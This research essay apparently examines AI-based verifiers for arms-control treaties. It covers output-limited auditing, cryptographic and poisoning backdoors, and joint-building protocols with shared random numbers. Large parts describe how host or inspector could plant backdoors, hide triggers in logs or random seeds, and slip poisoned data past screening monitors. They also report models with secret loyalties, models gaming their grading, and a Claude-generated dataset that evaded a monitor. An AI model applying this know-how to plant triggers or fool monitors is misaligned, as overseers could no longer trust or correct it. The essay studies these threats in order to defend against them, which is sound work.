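This problem also affects Agentic Witnessing, which signs its verdicts with Ed25519. Hartl, Annessi and Zseby (2017), in *A Subliminal Channel in EdDSA*, found a high-capacity channel in the signature family that includes Ed25519, and concluded that no existing countermeasure gave sufficient protection. Rowstron's 80 bits do not include the signatures. Ordinary published code, not the language model, produces the signatures, so a backdoor in the weights alone could not exploit the channel. Tampered signing code could, and it might send far more than 80 bits. An inspector in another country needs the signature to be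 sure that the host has not changed the verdict on the way, but one who can stand beside the machine and watch a red or green light does not.

### A working system with a question budget

In Agentic Witnessing, the verifier, which Rowstron calls the auditor, sits in a trusted execution environment between a program that devises the inspector's questions and one that gives access to the host's files. Before the audit, the host signs a ticket that fixes the number of questions and the number of times the auditor may request data for each one, for instance 40 questions and 50 requests per question. The auditor can list, read or search the files. A filter written in ordinary code then blocks any response other than one of the four permitted words. The inspector's program chooses each question based on earlier answers, but never receives an explanation.

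In Rowstron's test on 21 published papers, two of the five main questions had a clear expected answer: whether the code implemented the paper, and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. When given the right papers, the system gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases. It always answered "no" to both questions when given the wrong papers.

The five exceptions all came from incomplete repositories. One lacked the changes to the Linux operating system that its paper described. Another lacked the experiment scripts, apparently because they were in a different version of the code, which the paper named. The verdict on the second repository was right about the files but would have been unfair to the researchers. A treaty host that handed over an incomplete folder could trigger a false alarm in the same way.

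The test also showed how much an inspector can cover with a budget of 40 questions. Covering all five main questions took 23 to 54 smaller ones per paper, and 38 on average. Seven of the 21 audits went over 40, and the longest, at 54 questions, could have released up to 108 bits. A tighter budget would protect the host better, but the inspector would have to leave some questions only partly answered. The audits lasted from about 20 to 85 minutes.

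Rowstron then gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the code and papers and compared its answers with the system's. The two agreed on all 42 answers to the clear questions and disagreed on 11 of the other 63. Some of the disagreements look like false alarms. In one case, the system reported insecure home-made cryptography, but the coding tool found a standard library used correctly. Both relied on the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. If honest errors occurred at anything like this rate, deliberate false alarms would be easy to pass off as mistakes.

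The model can run in either of two places. A small open-weight model, such as one with 8 billion weights, can run entirely inside the protected environment, so the files never leave it. A stronger commercial model can run on its provider's servers, but then the provider sees whatever the auditor reads. The host supplies its own account with the provider, so an existing confidentiality contract can apply. Rowstron tested only the remote version and simulated the protected environment, because the computer's processor did not support one. The results are therefore evidence about how well a strong model reads code, but not about the hardware protection or the smaller model.

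An inspected company might accept the remote version, but a state could hardly send its secret training logs to a company in the rival's territory, because limiting the verdict doesn't limit what that company learns from the files. The choice between privacy and ability may be getting easier. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, report that major cloud providers now offer protected hardware that can run large models in practice.

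Duddu and He instead let their model answer in free text. They train it to resist revealing sensitive passages, and a monitor rewrites any answer that still seems to contain one. This makes sense when the model is honest and the danger comes from the people questioning it. But a model built by a rival could encode a secret in its choice between two harmless words, and a monitor looking for sensitive content would not flag it. For a treaty, a short list of permitted answers is safer, even though it makes the verifier less informative.

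### No protection against false clearance

A program that never opens the host's files and prints "compliant" every time leaks nothing, because the inspector can predict its whole output in advance and so H(T) is zero. It would pass any test of the output limit, but it is exactly what the inspector fears from a verifier built by the host.

The output limit can even make a false clearance harder to discover, because it removes the explanation that might have exposed the mistake. Agentic Witnessing keeps a full log of each audit, including the auditor's reasons. Both sides get a copy, but only the host has the key to decrypt it. The host can therefore use the log to defend itself against a false alarm, but has a strong incentive to keep it encrypted after a false clearance.

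Rowstron suggests that the inspector could ask whether the files contain instructions meant to manipulate the auditor. But the answer would come from the model those instructions may already have manipulated, and it too would be a single word with no reasons given.

Limiting the verifier's output lets the host accept a model whose weights it distrusts, because the host can calculate beforehand how many bits the model could leak. The inspector has no comparable figure for the damage a false clearance could do, since one wrong "compliant" verdict can conceal an entire training run.

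## How either side could hide a backdoor in the verifier

An output limit caps how much a dishonest model can leak, but it doesn't show whether the model is dishonest. Two kinds of backdoor matter most for a treaty, one that helps the host and one that helps the inspector.

The host could hide a backdoor that makes the verifier clear any record containing a secret mark. Suppose the host helped build the verifier for the compute-limit treaty and made it answer "compliant" whenever a log contains a certain odd sequence of job names. The host could then run its five linked jobs under those names and pass the inspection. Because the host writes the records, it can make the mark as long as it likes and use it only when it has something to hide.

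The inspector's backdoor changes the verdict when the records contain a fact that the inspector wants to learn, such as the use of a certain training method. The inspector cannot write in the host's files, so the trigger has to be something the host would have put there anyway. The host knows its own secrets, so it can test for the backdoor by removing all signs of the method from a log and seeing whether the verdict changes. The inspector could defeat that test by adding a second condition that it controls. For instance, if the inspector may phrase its own questions, the backdoor could stay inactive until a question contains a particular phrase. Fixing the questions in the treaty text would prevent this.

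### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A dishonest verifier might not need a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors from "secret loyalties". A model with a secret loyalty works for the attacker across many situations, without a specific trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. An attacker might plant either by the same method, such as adding examples to the training data, but a secret loyalty requires a more capable model. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time were not yet aware or capable enough to scheme in this way, but might be soon.

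A verifier loyal to the host would work out whose logs it was reading and approve the host's violations whether or not they were marked, so stripping odd names and comments from the logs would not help the inspector. But the inspector could catch it by putting ordinary violations in a test, unless the verifier could tell the test from a real inspection. A verifier with a backdoor doesn't need that ability, because it misjudges only marked violations.

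### Six ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor at any stage from the first training data to the machine in the inspection room.

| Entry point | What the attacker does | Who is well placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds examples that teach the model to respond to the trigger | Either side, if it supplies data; outsiders, if the data come from the internet |
| Code | Alters the training program or the software that feeds records to the model | Whoever writes or maintains the software |
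| Random numbers | Replaces the random numbers used in training with chosen ones | Whoever runs the training |
| Starting model | Plants the backdoor before work on the verifier begins | The model's developer, or anyone who tampered with its data |
| Later fine-tuning | Adds the backdoor during further training, for example in an update | Whoever prepares the update |
| The machine that runs the verifier | Loads different weights, or changes the verdict on its way out | The host, if it owns the machine |

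Banerjee and Aarne consider training data the main route for inserting a backdoor. Text on the public internet is the easiest to poison, since the attacker needs no access to the developer. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety rules. But an outsider cannot be sure that poisoned text will get past the developer's filters. An insider with access to the private data used in later training can study the filters first. A state that helps build the verifier would have that access.

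They worry less about direct changes to the weights than about someone swapping the whole model for a poisoned one, because crude changes leave traces. Setting many weights to zero is easy to see, and adding noise raises the model's error sharply compared with saved copies. However, a careful attacker would choose changes that leave the error the same. To guard against a swap, they recommend checking the hash of the weights at each stage.

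### Undetectable by queries

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are backdoors no practical test can detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then secretly tell paying customers which few digits to change in an application so that the model approves it. A host that knew what mark to add to its logs could get the verifier to approve them in the same way.

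Their definition starts from an honest training procedure, which produces a model h. The attacker's procedure produces a different model, h̃, together with a secret key. Write the two possible verdicts as 1 and −1. Given any input x, the key lets the attacker find a slightly altered input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for an examiner who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for an examiner who also has the full description of the model, including its weights.

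The black-box theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), including a verifier with two verdicts. It relies on digital signatures that anyone can check with a public key. The altered model treats one part of its input as a message and another as a possible signature for that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original.

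Random testing would almost certainly miss this kind of backdoor. Suppose a random string has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being a valid signature. An inspector who tried a billion records a second for a century would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts and have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a valid one. A cleverer search would do no better unless it broke the signature scheme. Seeing marked records doesn't help the inspector produce new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

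The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise the signature check, so an inspector with the weights might find it. The inspector still couldn't produce a record that triggers the backdoor, but an unexplained signature check in a treaty verifier would be reason enough to reject the model.

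### Undetectable even with the weights

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. Its verdict is the sign of

w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

Here x is the input written as a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and gᵢ·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training sets only the weights w₁ to w_m and leaves the random numbers as they were drawn.

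This is why an attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant the backdoor. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, so that for some secret list k, every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, and cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt). All the terms change sign, so the verdict flips. This works whatever values training gives the wᵢ, so the attacker can run the agreed program faithfully on the agreed data.

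If a backdoor is hidden through the random numbers used in training, an inspector could check every line of code and every training example and find nothing wrong. Repeating the training with the same random numbers would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that several parties generate the random numbers together, so that no single party controls them.

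Even an examiner who sees the random numbers could not tell that they are not genuine without solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar theorem covers single-layer networks built from ReLUs, simple units that turn negative numbers into zero, but it assumes instead that finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network is hard. A fast method for the lattice problem would undo the first of these white-box results but not the ReLU one, and the signature backdoor would still work as long as some one-way function exists.

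These white-box backdoors are easy to copy, which is a weakness for the attacker. The mark is always the same list k, so anyone who sees a record with and without it can subtract one from the other to find k, then mark any record. More importantly, a language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the initial random weights could survive such training. Their theorem therefore does not show that bad random numbers alone could compromise a large verifier, but it is a good reason not to let one side choose them.

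Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be rebuilt at a similar size, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, weights that stayed fixed during training would look suspicious.

### Language models and obfuscated weights

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method. It assumes that the honest developer obfuscates the finished model, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Companies might do this to protect trade secrets. A backdoored model can look just like an honest one when both are obfuscated. This backdoor is also non-replicable.

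Kalavasis and colleagues needed a different approach for language models because words, unlike numbers, cannot change by tiny amounts. They used steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

| Result | Models covered | What the examiner may have | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
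| Random Fourier features, 2022 | One hidden layer of cosines with fixed random numbers | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network, 2022 | One hidden layer of ReLUs with fixed random numbers | The same | Finding the hidden group is hard |
| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | Any neural network, if the honest version is also obfuscated | Full obfuscated model | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
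| Language models, 2024 | Language models, using the same tools | Full obfuscated model | As for obfuscated networks, plus a suitable way to hide messages in text |

The parties to a treaty can avoid the condition in the 2024 theorem by refusing any obfuscated model. "Undetectable" always means indistinguishable from what an honest builder would have produced, so a backdoor is harder to disguise when the agreed procedure is plainer. No theorem in the table shows that a large language model trained in the ordinary way, with its weights open to both sides, can hide a backdoor from every efficient examiner. But the lack of such a theorem doesn't give the inspector a method for finding a backdoor.

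### A limit on what poisoned data can hide

The theorems all give the attacker some control beyond the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this extra control matters. If an attacker can only label examples, marking which ones should set off the backdoor, the model can learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs only through those labels. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic one would be, the attacker cannot install the backdoor this way.

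Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result is of limited use to an inspector, because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers and a host would be unlikely to hand over marked logs. It would be more useful after a defector or a leak had supplied some, because the inspector could then learn the rule and search old records for other times it was used. The result also doesn't cover attackers who choose the random numbers, edit the weights directly or design special training inputs. Limiting each side to supplying labelled examples would rule out the cryptographic kind of backdoor, but simpler ones would remain possible.

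### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their basic example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that the count starts again at zero when it reaches n. P gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs, chosen at random. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each input to P now looks random, so P will probably be right on the inputs it receives even if it is wrong on x + y itself. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 201 times with new random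 numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of error falls below one in a thousand.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors in machine learning models, even without access to the weights. The proof requires the correct answers, rather than the suspect model, to come close to following certain simple patterns, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.

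The hardest questions for a treaty verifier don't seem to meet these conditions. Nobody knows how to split a training log into random-looking logs whose verdicts combine into the verdict on the original. Adding up the computation in a log can be split this way, but the parties can use ordinary code for that.

Another approach is to add random noise to the input and average the answers. The 2022 paper proved that this works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a host that writes its own logs can use a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all the inputs near the chosen one, so averaging over them still gives the attacker's answer.

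### How little poison is enough

Experiments show that attackers can plant backdoors in ordinary models without cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that a small number of samples may be enough for a model of any size, though the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading models.

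Spot checks are nearly useless for finding so few malicious documents. If 250 documents in a training set of 100 million were malicious, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it.

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones, written for users with other names or none, and without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

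The longer training did not cause this. With the poisoned lists alone and the same number of training steps, the model still never answered in German. Even with twenty times as many poisoned lists, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly attributes German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. If n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

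L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76. The formula matches the general shape of the results, but it does not explain why very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

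The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In one test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%, while under a normal instruction it was 4.5%. These language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested the effect in full fine-tuning of larger models.

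Even so, the finding exposes a weakness in an obvious plan for building a verifier. Under this plan, each side supplies half of the examples, and the inspector trains a trial model on the host's half to check for backdoors. The trial model might show no sign of a backdoor, but adding the inspector's own clean half could complete one. The parties would need to test a model trained on the whole mixture. They could also rewrite all the examples in one format, so that nothing distinguishes one side's from the other's. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardising such features as a defence but have not tested it on mixed data from different sources.

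### Data that passes screening

Screening the examples one by one can also miss harmful training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data had to pass a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

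Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that the monitor examined each example in a dataset separately. It passed the dataset if it flagged fewer than 10% of the examples, or fewer than 100 in total. Claude produced nine datasets that passed. One contained stories about natural beekeeping that treated human intervention as an intrusion, and a model trained on it later described human oversight of AI as a "surveillance device on cognition".

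The experiment deliberately favoured the attacker and tested only one of several defences. It also produced general misbehaviour rather than a backdoor with a precise trigger, so it does not show that Claude could plant a host's secret mark. But a state negotiating a treaty might well have the same advantage as Claude, because if the parties agree on a screening program and each keeps a copy, each can practise against it in private until its data pass. A stricter threshold would help only if the monitor recognised the harmful examples. Banerjee and Aarne describe another attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

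A suspicious party might try to clean the finished model by training it further on good examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of standard test questions, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding task. The researchers had not meant to plant a trigger. They knew which prompts to try because they had chosen the original training data, but an inspector who received only the cleaned model would have to guess.

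## Building one verifier together

If each side distrusts a verifier that the other has built, they could build one together. Scher and Thiergart suggest this for an "evaluations bot", a system that would test a country's AI models with direct access to their weights. Few states would grant a foreign official that access. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that joint development makes each side more likely to trust and use the result. They also warn that a rival could use its place in the project to insert "verification backdoors" and later fake compliance.

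A joint project therefore needs rules about who may propose and who may refuse at each step. One workable order is as follows.

| Step | Who proposes | Who may veto | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and labelled examples | Either side | Either side | A loophole that fits a planned violation |
| Starting model | Either side or a third party | Either side | A backdoor already in the weights |
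| Code | One side drafts each part | The other side | A hidden error that changes verdicts or leaks secrets |
| Training data | Each side supplies a share | The other side, up to a quota | Examples that teach a trigger, or gaps where it plans to cheat |
| Random numbers | Both at once | Nobody | Chosen numbers that carry a backdoor |
| Training | Both sign the order to start | Either side, by not signing | Other data or weights slipped in during the run |
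| Sealing | Both | Either side, until the seal closes | A different model in the inspection room |

The treaty defines what the verifier must decide, but its wording will leave room for argument, so the parties also need sample records with agreed verdicts. Each side could label the same few hundred records independently and then compare. Suppose one side treats the five linked jobs from the earlier example as one training run and the other treats them as five. Training the verifier can't settle that disagreement, and it is better to discover it during negotiations than during an inspection. A party planning to cheat would use this step to argue for a "compliant" label on something it plans to do. That could look like an honest difference of interpretation, and if the argument succeeded, the party wouldn't need a backdoor in the verifier.

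### Whose weights to start from

A verifier that can read unfamiliar code has to start from a large model trained on a great deal of text. The leading AI powers could supply the computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 30 billion weights on 600 billion tokens would therefore take about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the example treaty. A strong model needs more text than that, but know-how is scarcer. Few states have it, and to train a model jointly they would have to show a rival the methods they want to protect. A joint project will therefore probably start from weights that someone else has trained.

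Whoever trained those weights could have cheated in all the ways the joint project is supposed to prevent. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for deep networks meeting three conditions, a malicious trainer can keep a secret that gives it far more power than anyone else to produce adversarial examples (inputs designed to mislead the model). The trainer could also use the secret openly to prove that it trained the model, but this would not show whether the weights are safe to use.

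States have faced a similar choice over nuclear technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a harder case in *Verification for International AI Governance*. When Washington considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan, Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the United States block the use of Pakistani weapons, and no method available at the time could resolve the doubt. Inherited weights are closer to the Pakistani case, because they are not a simple idea that the recipient could check and build for itself.

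The parties might prefer a model that neither of them made and whose training history is public. The research group EleutherAI published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) used three of these models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The largest had only 1 billion weights, so the parties might have to accept a much less capable model to get one whose training they can trace.

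### Code and data

The ordinary code around the model is short enough to read, but a reader can still miss something. In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, sponsored a contest to write warhead-inspection code that looked innocent but secretly allowed cheating. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* describes the winning program, by Linus Åkesson, as short, simple and readable. But the program could make an inspector accept a fake warhead under conditions an adversary could arrange. At the time there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms control.

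The training code needs the same scrutiny. Harack and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that produces a model whose abilities stay hidden until a query contains a password.

Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and paying large bounties to people who find flaws. Harack and colleagues suggest raising the reward with each new version and paying only whoever registers a flaw first, which encourages quick reporting. Bounties should attract independent programmers, but they are less likely to persuade an intelligence service to report a flaw it could use.

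Each side could supply training examples for the verifier and veto some of the other's. But a party could use its vetoes to cheat. For example, a host that plans to disguise AI training as routine testing might remove every example of that disguise. A quota of perhaps one veto per twenty examples would limit this, as would a record of what each side removed.

Once both sides accept the data, they can hash each file and freeze the list. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to show after training which data went into a network, but the hashes can't show whether those data were harmless. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a proof of the training data that outsiders can check with little computation even if the trainer is malicious, but a poisoned file that both sides accepted would pass this check too.

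The data have to be final before anyone draws the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows a model's current weights can design examples that push them in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by reordering ordinary examples. If nobody knows the starting weights or the order yet, the attacker can't tailor the data to them.

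### Random numbers that neither side can choose

Two parties who distrust each other can draw a random number together using a method called commit and reveal. Keybase's *cryptographic coin flipping* illustrates this with two people settling a coin toss by message. Alice writes down "I call heads" with some private remarks, and sends Barb only the hash of the text. Barb flips the coin and announces the result. Alice then reveals the text, and Barb hashes it to check that Alice has not changed the call. Without the private remarks, Barb could hash "I call heads" and "I call tails" and see which one matched Alice's hash.

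For a verifier, the host would pick a secret random number a and the inspector a secret random number b, each with 256 binary digits. Both publish their hashes. Only when both hashes are public do they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them into

c = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the two digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. With four digits, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. If a is truly random, every value of c is equally likely whatever the inspector picked, and the same holds in reverse. One honest party is enough.

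The parties can then tie c to the frozen data. Choi and colleagues calculate a seed, the number from which a computer generates all the other random numbers in training, by hashing the hashes of all the training examples together with one more number. In their version the trainer picks that last number from about 4.3 billion possibilities. A joint project could use c instead:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ c).

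Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, and ∘ means joining the values end to end. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed. A public generator expands the seed s into the starting weights and the order of the data, and anyone who knows s can repeat the expansion. Neither side can then substitute the specially drawn numbers that the white-box backdoors rely on. The joint draws that Goldwasser and colleagues suggested would use a group of servers, at least one of which must be honest.

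The inspector could still cheat by copying the host's hash and later the host's number, so that c is always zero. Including each party's name in the text it hashes prevents this. It is harder to stop a party that waits for the other's number, works out the result and then refuses to reveal its own. If the two sides are drawing a single bit and a refusal leads to one fresh draw, a party that wants a 1 can raise its chance of getting it from 50% to 75% by refusing whenever the first result would be 0.

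*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) cites a 1986 proof by Cleve that no two-party protocol removes this advantage completely. In a protocol with k rounds, a cheat can always shift the odds by on the order of 1/k. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), a paper on blockchains, reduces the problem by using a preliminary round to draw the order in which the parties reveal their numbers, so nobody can plan on going last.

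For a verifier, the advantage is probably minor. Each refusal gives one more random draw, and a random draw would practically never produce numbers with the structure those backdoors need. Refusals are also visible, so a treaty could set a deadline of a few minutes for the reveal and treat missing it as a breach.

Joint random numbers protect only the training that the two sides do themselves. If the two sides start from inherited weights, the seed fixes the order of the new examples but not the starting weights, which both sides know before the draw and which may already contain a backdoor.

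### Training and sealing

Harack and colleagues propose running the machines in a data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would inspect and monitor. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. They think construction could start immediately, but they also point to security problems that have no publicly known robust solution.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a training run starts only after every required party has cryptographically signed it. The design in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) needs no shared machine. Each side brings computers that only that side has to trust, recomputes parts of the declared work, and compares its results with the other side's. The parties to a joint verifier could likewise check the finished weights by repeating the training.

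When training ends, both sides record the hash of the weights. Harack and colleagues also describe hardware that encrypts outgoing data with one key from each side, so that neither can decrypt it alone. Encrypting the verifier's weights this way would stop either side from taking a private copy before they agree on who may have one.

### The Chinese warhead verifier

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have worked out a joint procedure of this kind for warhead inspections. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) propose a neural network that uses neutron counts to determine whether an object is a real warhead. They want to avoid using a template because an inspector cannot be sure it is genuine, and because a template may leak secrets and works for only one warhead design.

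The host declares its nuclear materials, and the inspector models the declared objects on a computer under the host's supervision. The two sides then run the simulations, train the network and seal the trained program together. They also jointly prepare numbered plastic rods and bubble detectors, and the inspector picks some at random. For the measurement, the host arranges the rods in a pattern that the inspector doesn't know. The inspector switches on a neutron source and feeds the counts to the network.

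So far Lyu and colleagues have only simulated the equipment. In the simulation, neutrons strike a warhead 30 centimetres away. A plastic plate 10 centimetres thick stands on the far side of the warhead, with a grid of 1,024 detectors behind it. The plate has 400 holes, and rods fill 60% of them. The detector counts show the warhead's round outline without the plate, but not with it.

The model warhead follows a published simplified design with 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In one fake, the uranium is 49% uranium-235 instead of 96%, and another fake is missing 4 kilograms of the uranium. Each simulation produces a grid of counts and a label, 1 for real and 0 for fake. In the examples Lyu and colleagues show, the fakes give clearly lower counts.

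They also tested loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a real warhead, and counted "real" as the correct answer. They reason that a network that accepts the loose pieces is responding to the material rather than the design, so it protects the host's secrets. An inspector might object that a host could then present a box of uranium as a warhead and claim credit for dismantling it. Even without tampering, the choice of labels made the network safer for the host and less useful to the inspector.

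Lyu and colleagues withheld the shapes of the loose pieces and the details of the other warhead designs they tested, because these are secret. They say the network discriminates well, but give no accuracy figure or number of samples. *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post article in The Star, mentions millions of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither appears in the paper.

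No foreign party has taken part, so the institute has played both host and inspector. The article names three hurdles: training and testing the system on sensitive data, convincing China's military leaders that the system will not leak secrets, and persuading other countries, especially the United States. It reports that the project had cleared only the first. Convincing the military leaders may be harder than it sounds, because the inspector helps to model the declared objects. Lyu and colleagues do not explain how the two sides could simulate a secret design together without the host revealing it.

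The procedure also leaves the inspector exposed to backdoors. Lyu and colleagues criticise information barriers because each side must trust that the other has hidden no backdoor, but their network requires the same trust. They don't say who draws the random weights from which training starts, and they include no search for backdoors. A host that had planted one might use its secret rod pattern as the trigger. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 60% of 400 holes, although the plate and the randomness of neutron counts would blur the signal.

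Repeating the measurement would not necessarily help. Lyu and colleagues rely on repeated rounds, as the Princeton group did with its bubble detectors. They reason that 16 rounds would leave a cheater a 1 in 65,536 chance of escaping detection. This works if the cheater has to guess afresh each time, but a network with a backdoor could give the same wrong answer in all 16 rounds.

### A substitute for the simulator

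The Chinese project could generate its own training data because physicists know how neutrons behave. Two rival states can run the same simulation and check each other's results. But no comparable program can simulate how a laboratory would disguise a forbidden AI training run.

The nearest substitute is to stage small training runs, some honest and some not, and keep the records. Choi and colleagues did something like this to test their own detection methods. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and falsified the records in several ways. In one case they joined the first part of one run to the end of another. In others they added undeclared data to part of a run, or skipped between 5% and 95% of the data they claimed to have used. They knew the correct label for every record because they had done the cheating themselves.

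Such runs take little computation. By the rule of thumb above, each full run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 1% of the computation allowed under the example treaty would be enough for roughly 150,000 of them. The two sides could stage the runs together in a shared data centre and add code altered to hide its purpose, without either side having to reveal a real project.

It is less clear that a verifier trained on small staged runs would recognise a violation in a very large one, where the logs would also record thousands of chips, frequent hardware failures and many engineers. The parties also have little reason to share their best disguises and might want to save them. A host that helped to assemble the examples would know which tricks were missing from them. The inspector could invent as many disguises as it can, but it would have to think of the one the host was saving.

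### A third party as builder

The two sides could instead ask a neutral state or a treaty body to build the verifier. Past agreements offer some evidence of how willing states are to rely on outsiders. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements in *Who Watches?*, a short research project published by Uppsala University.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
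|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
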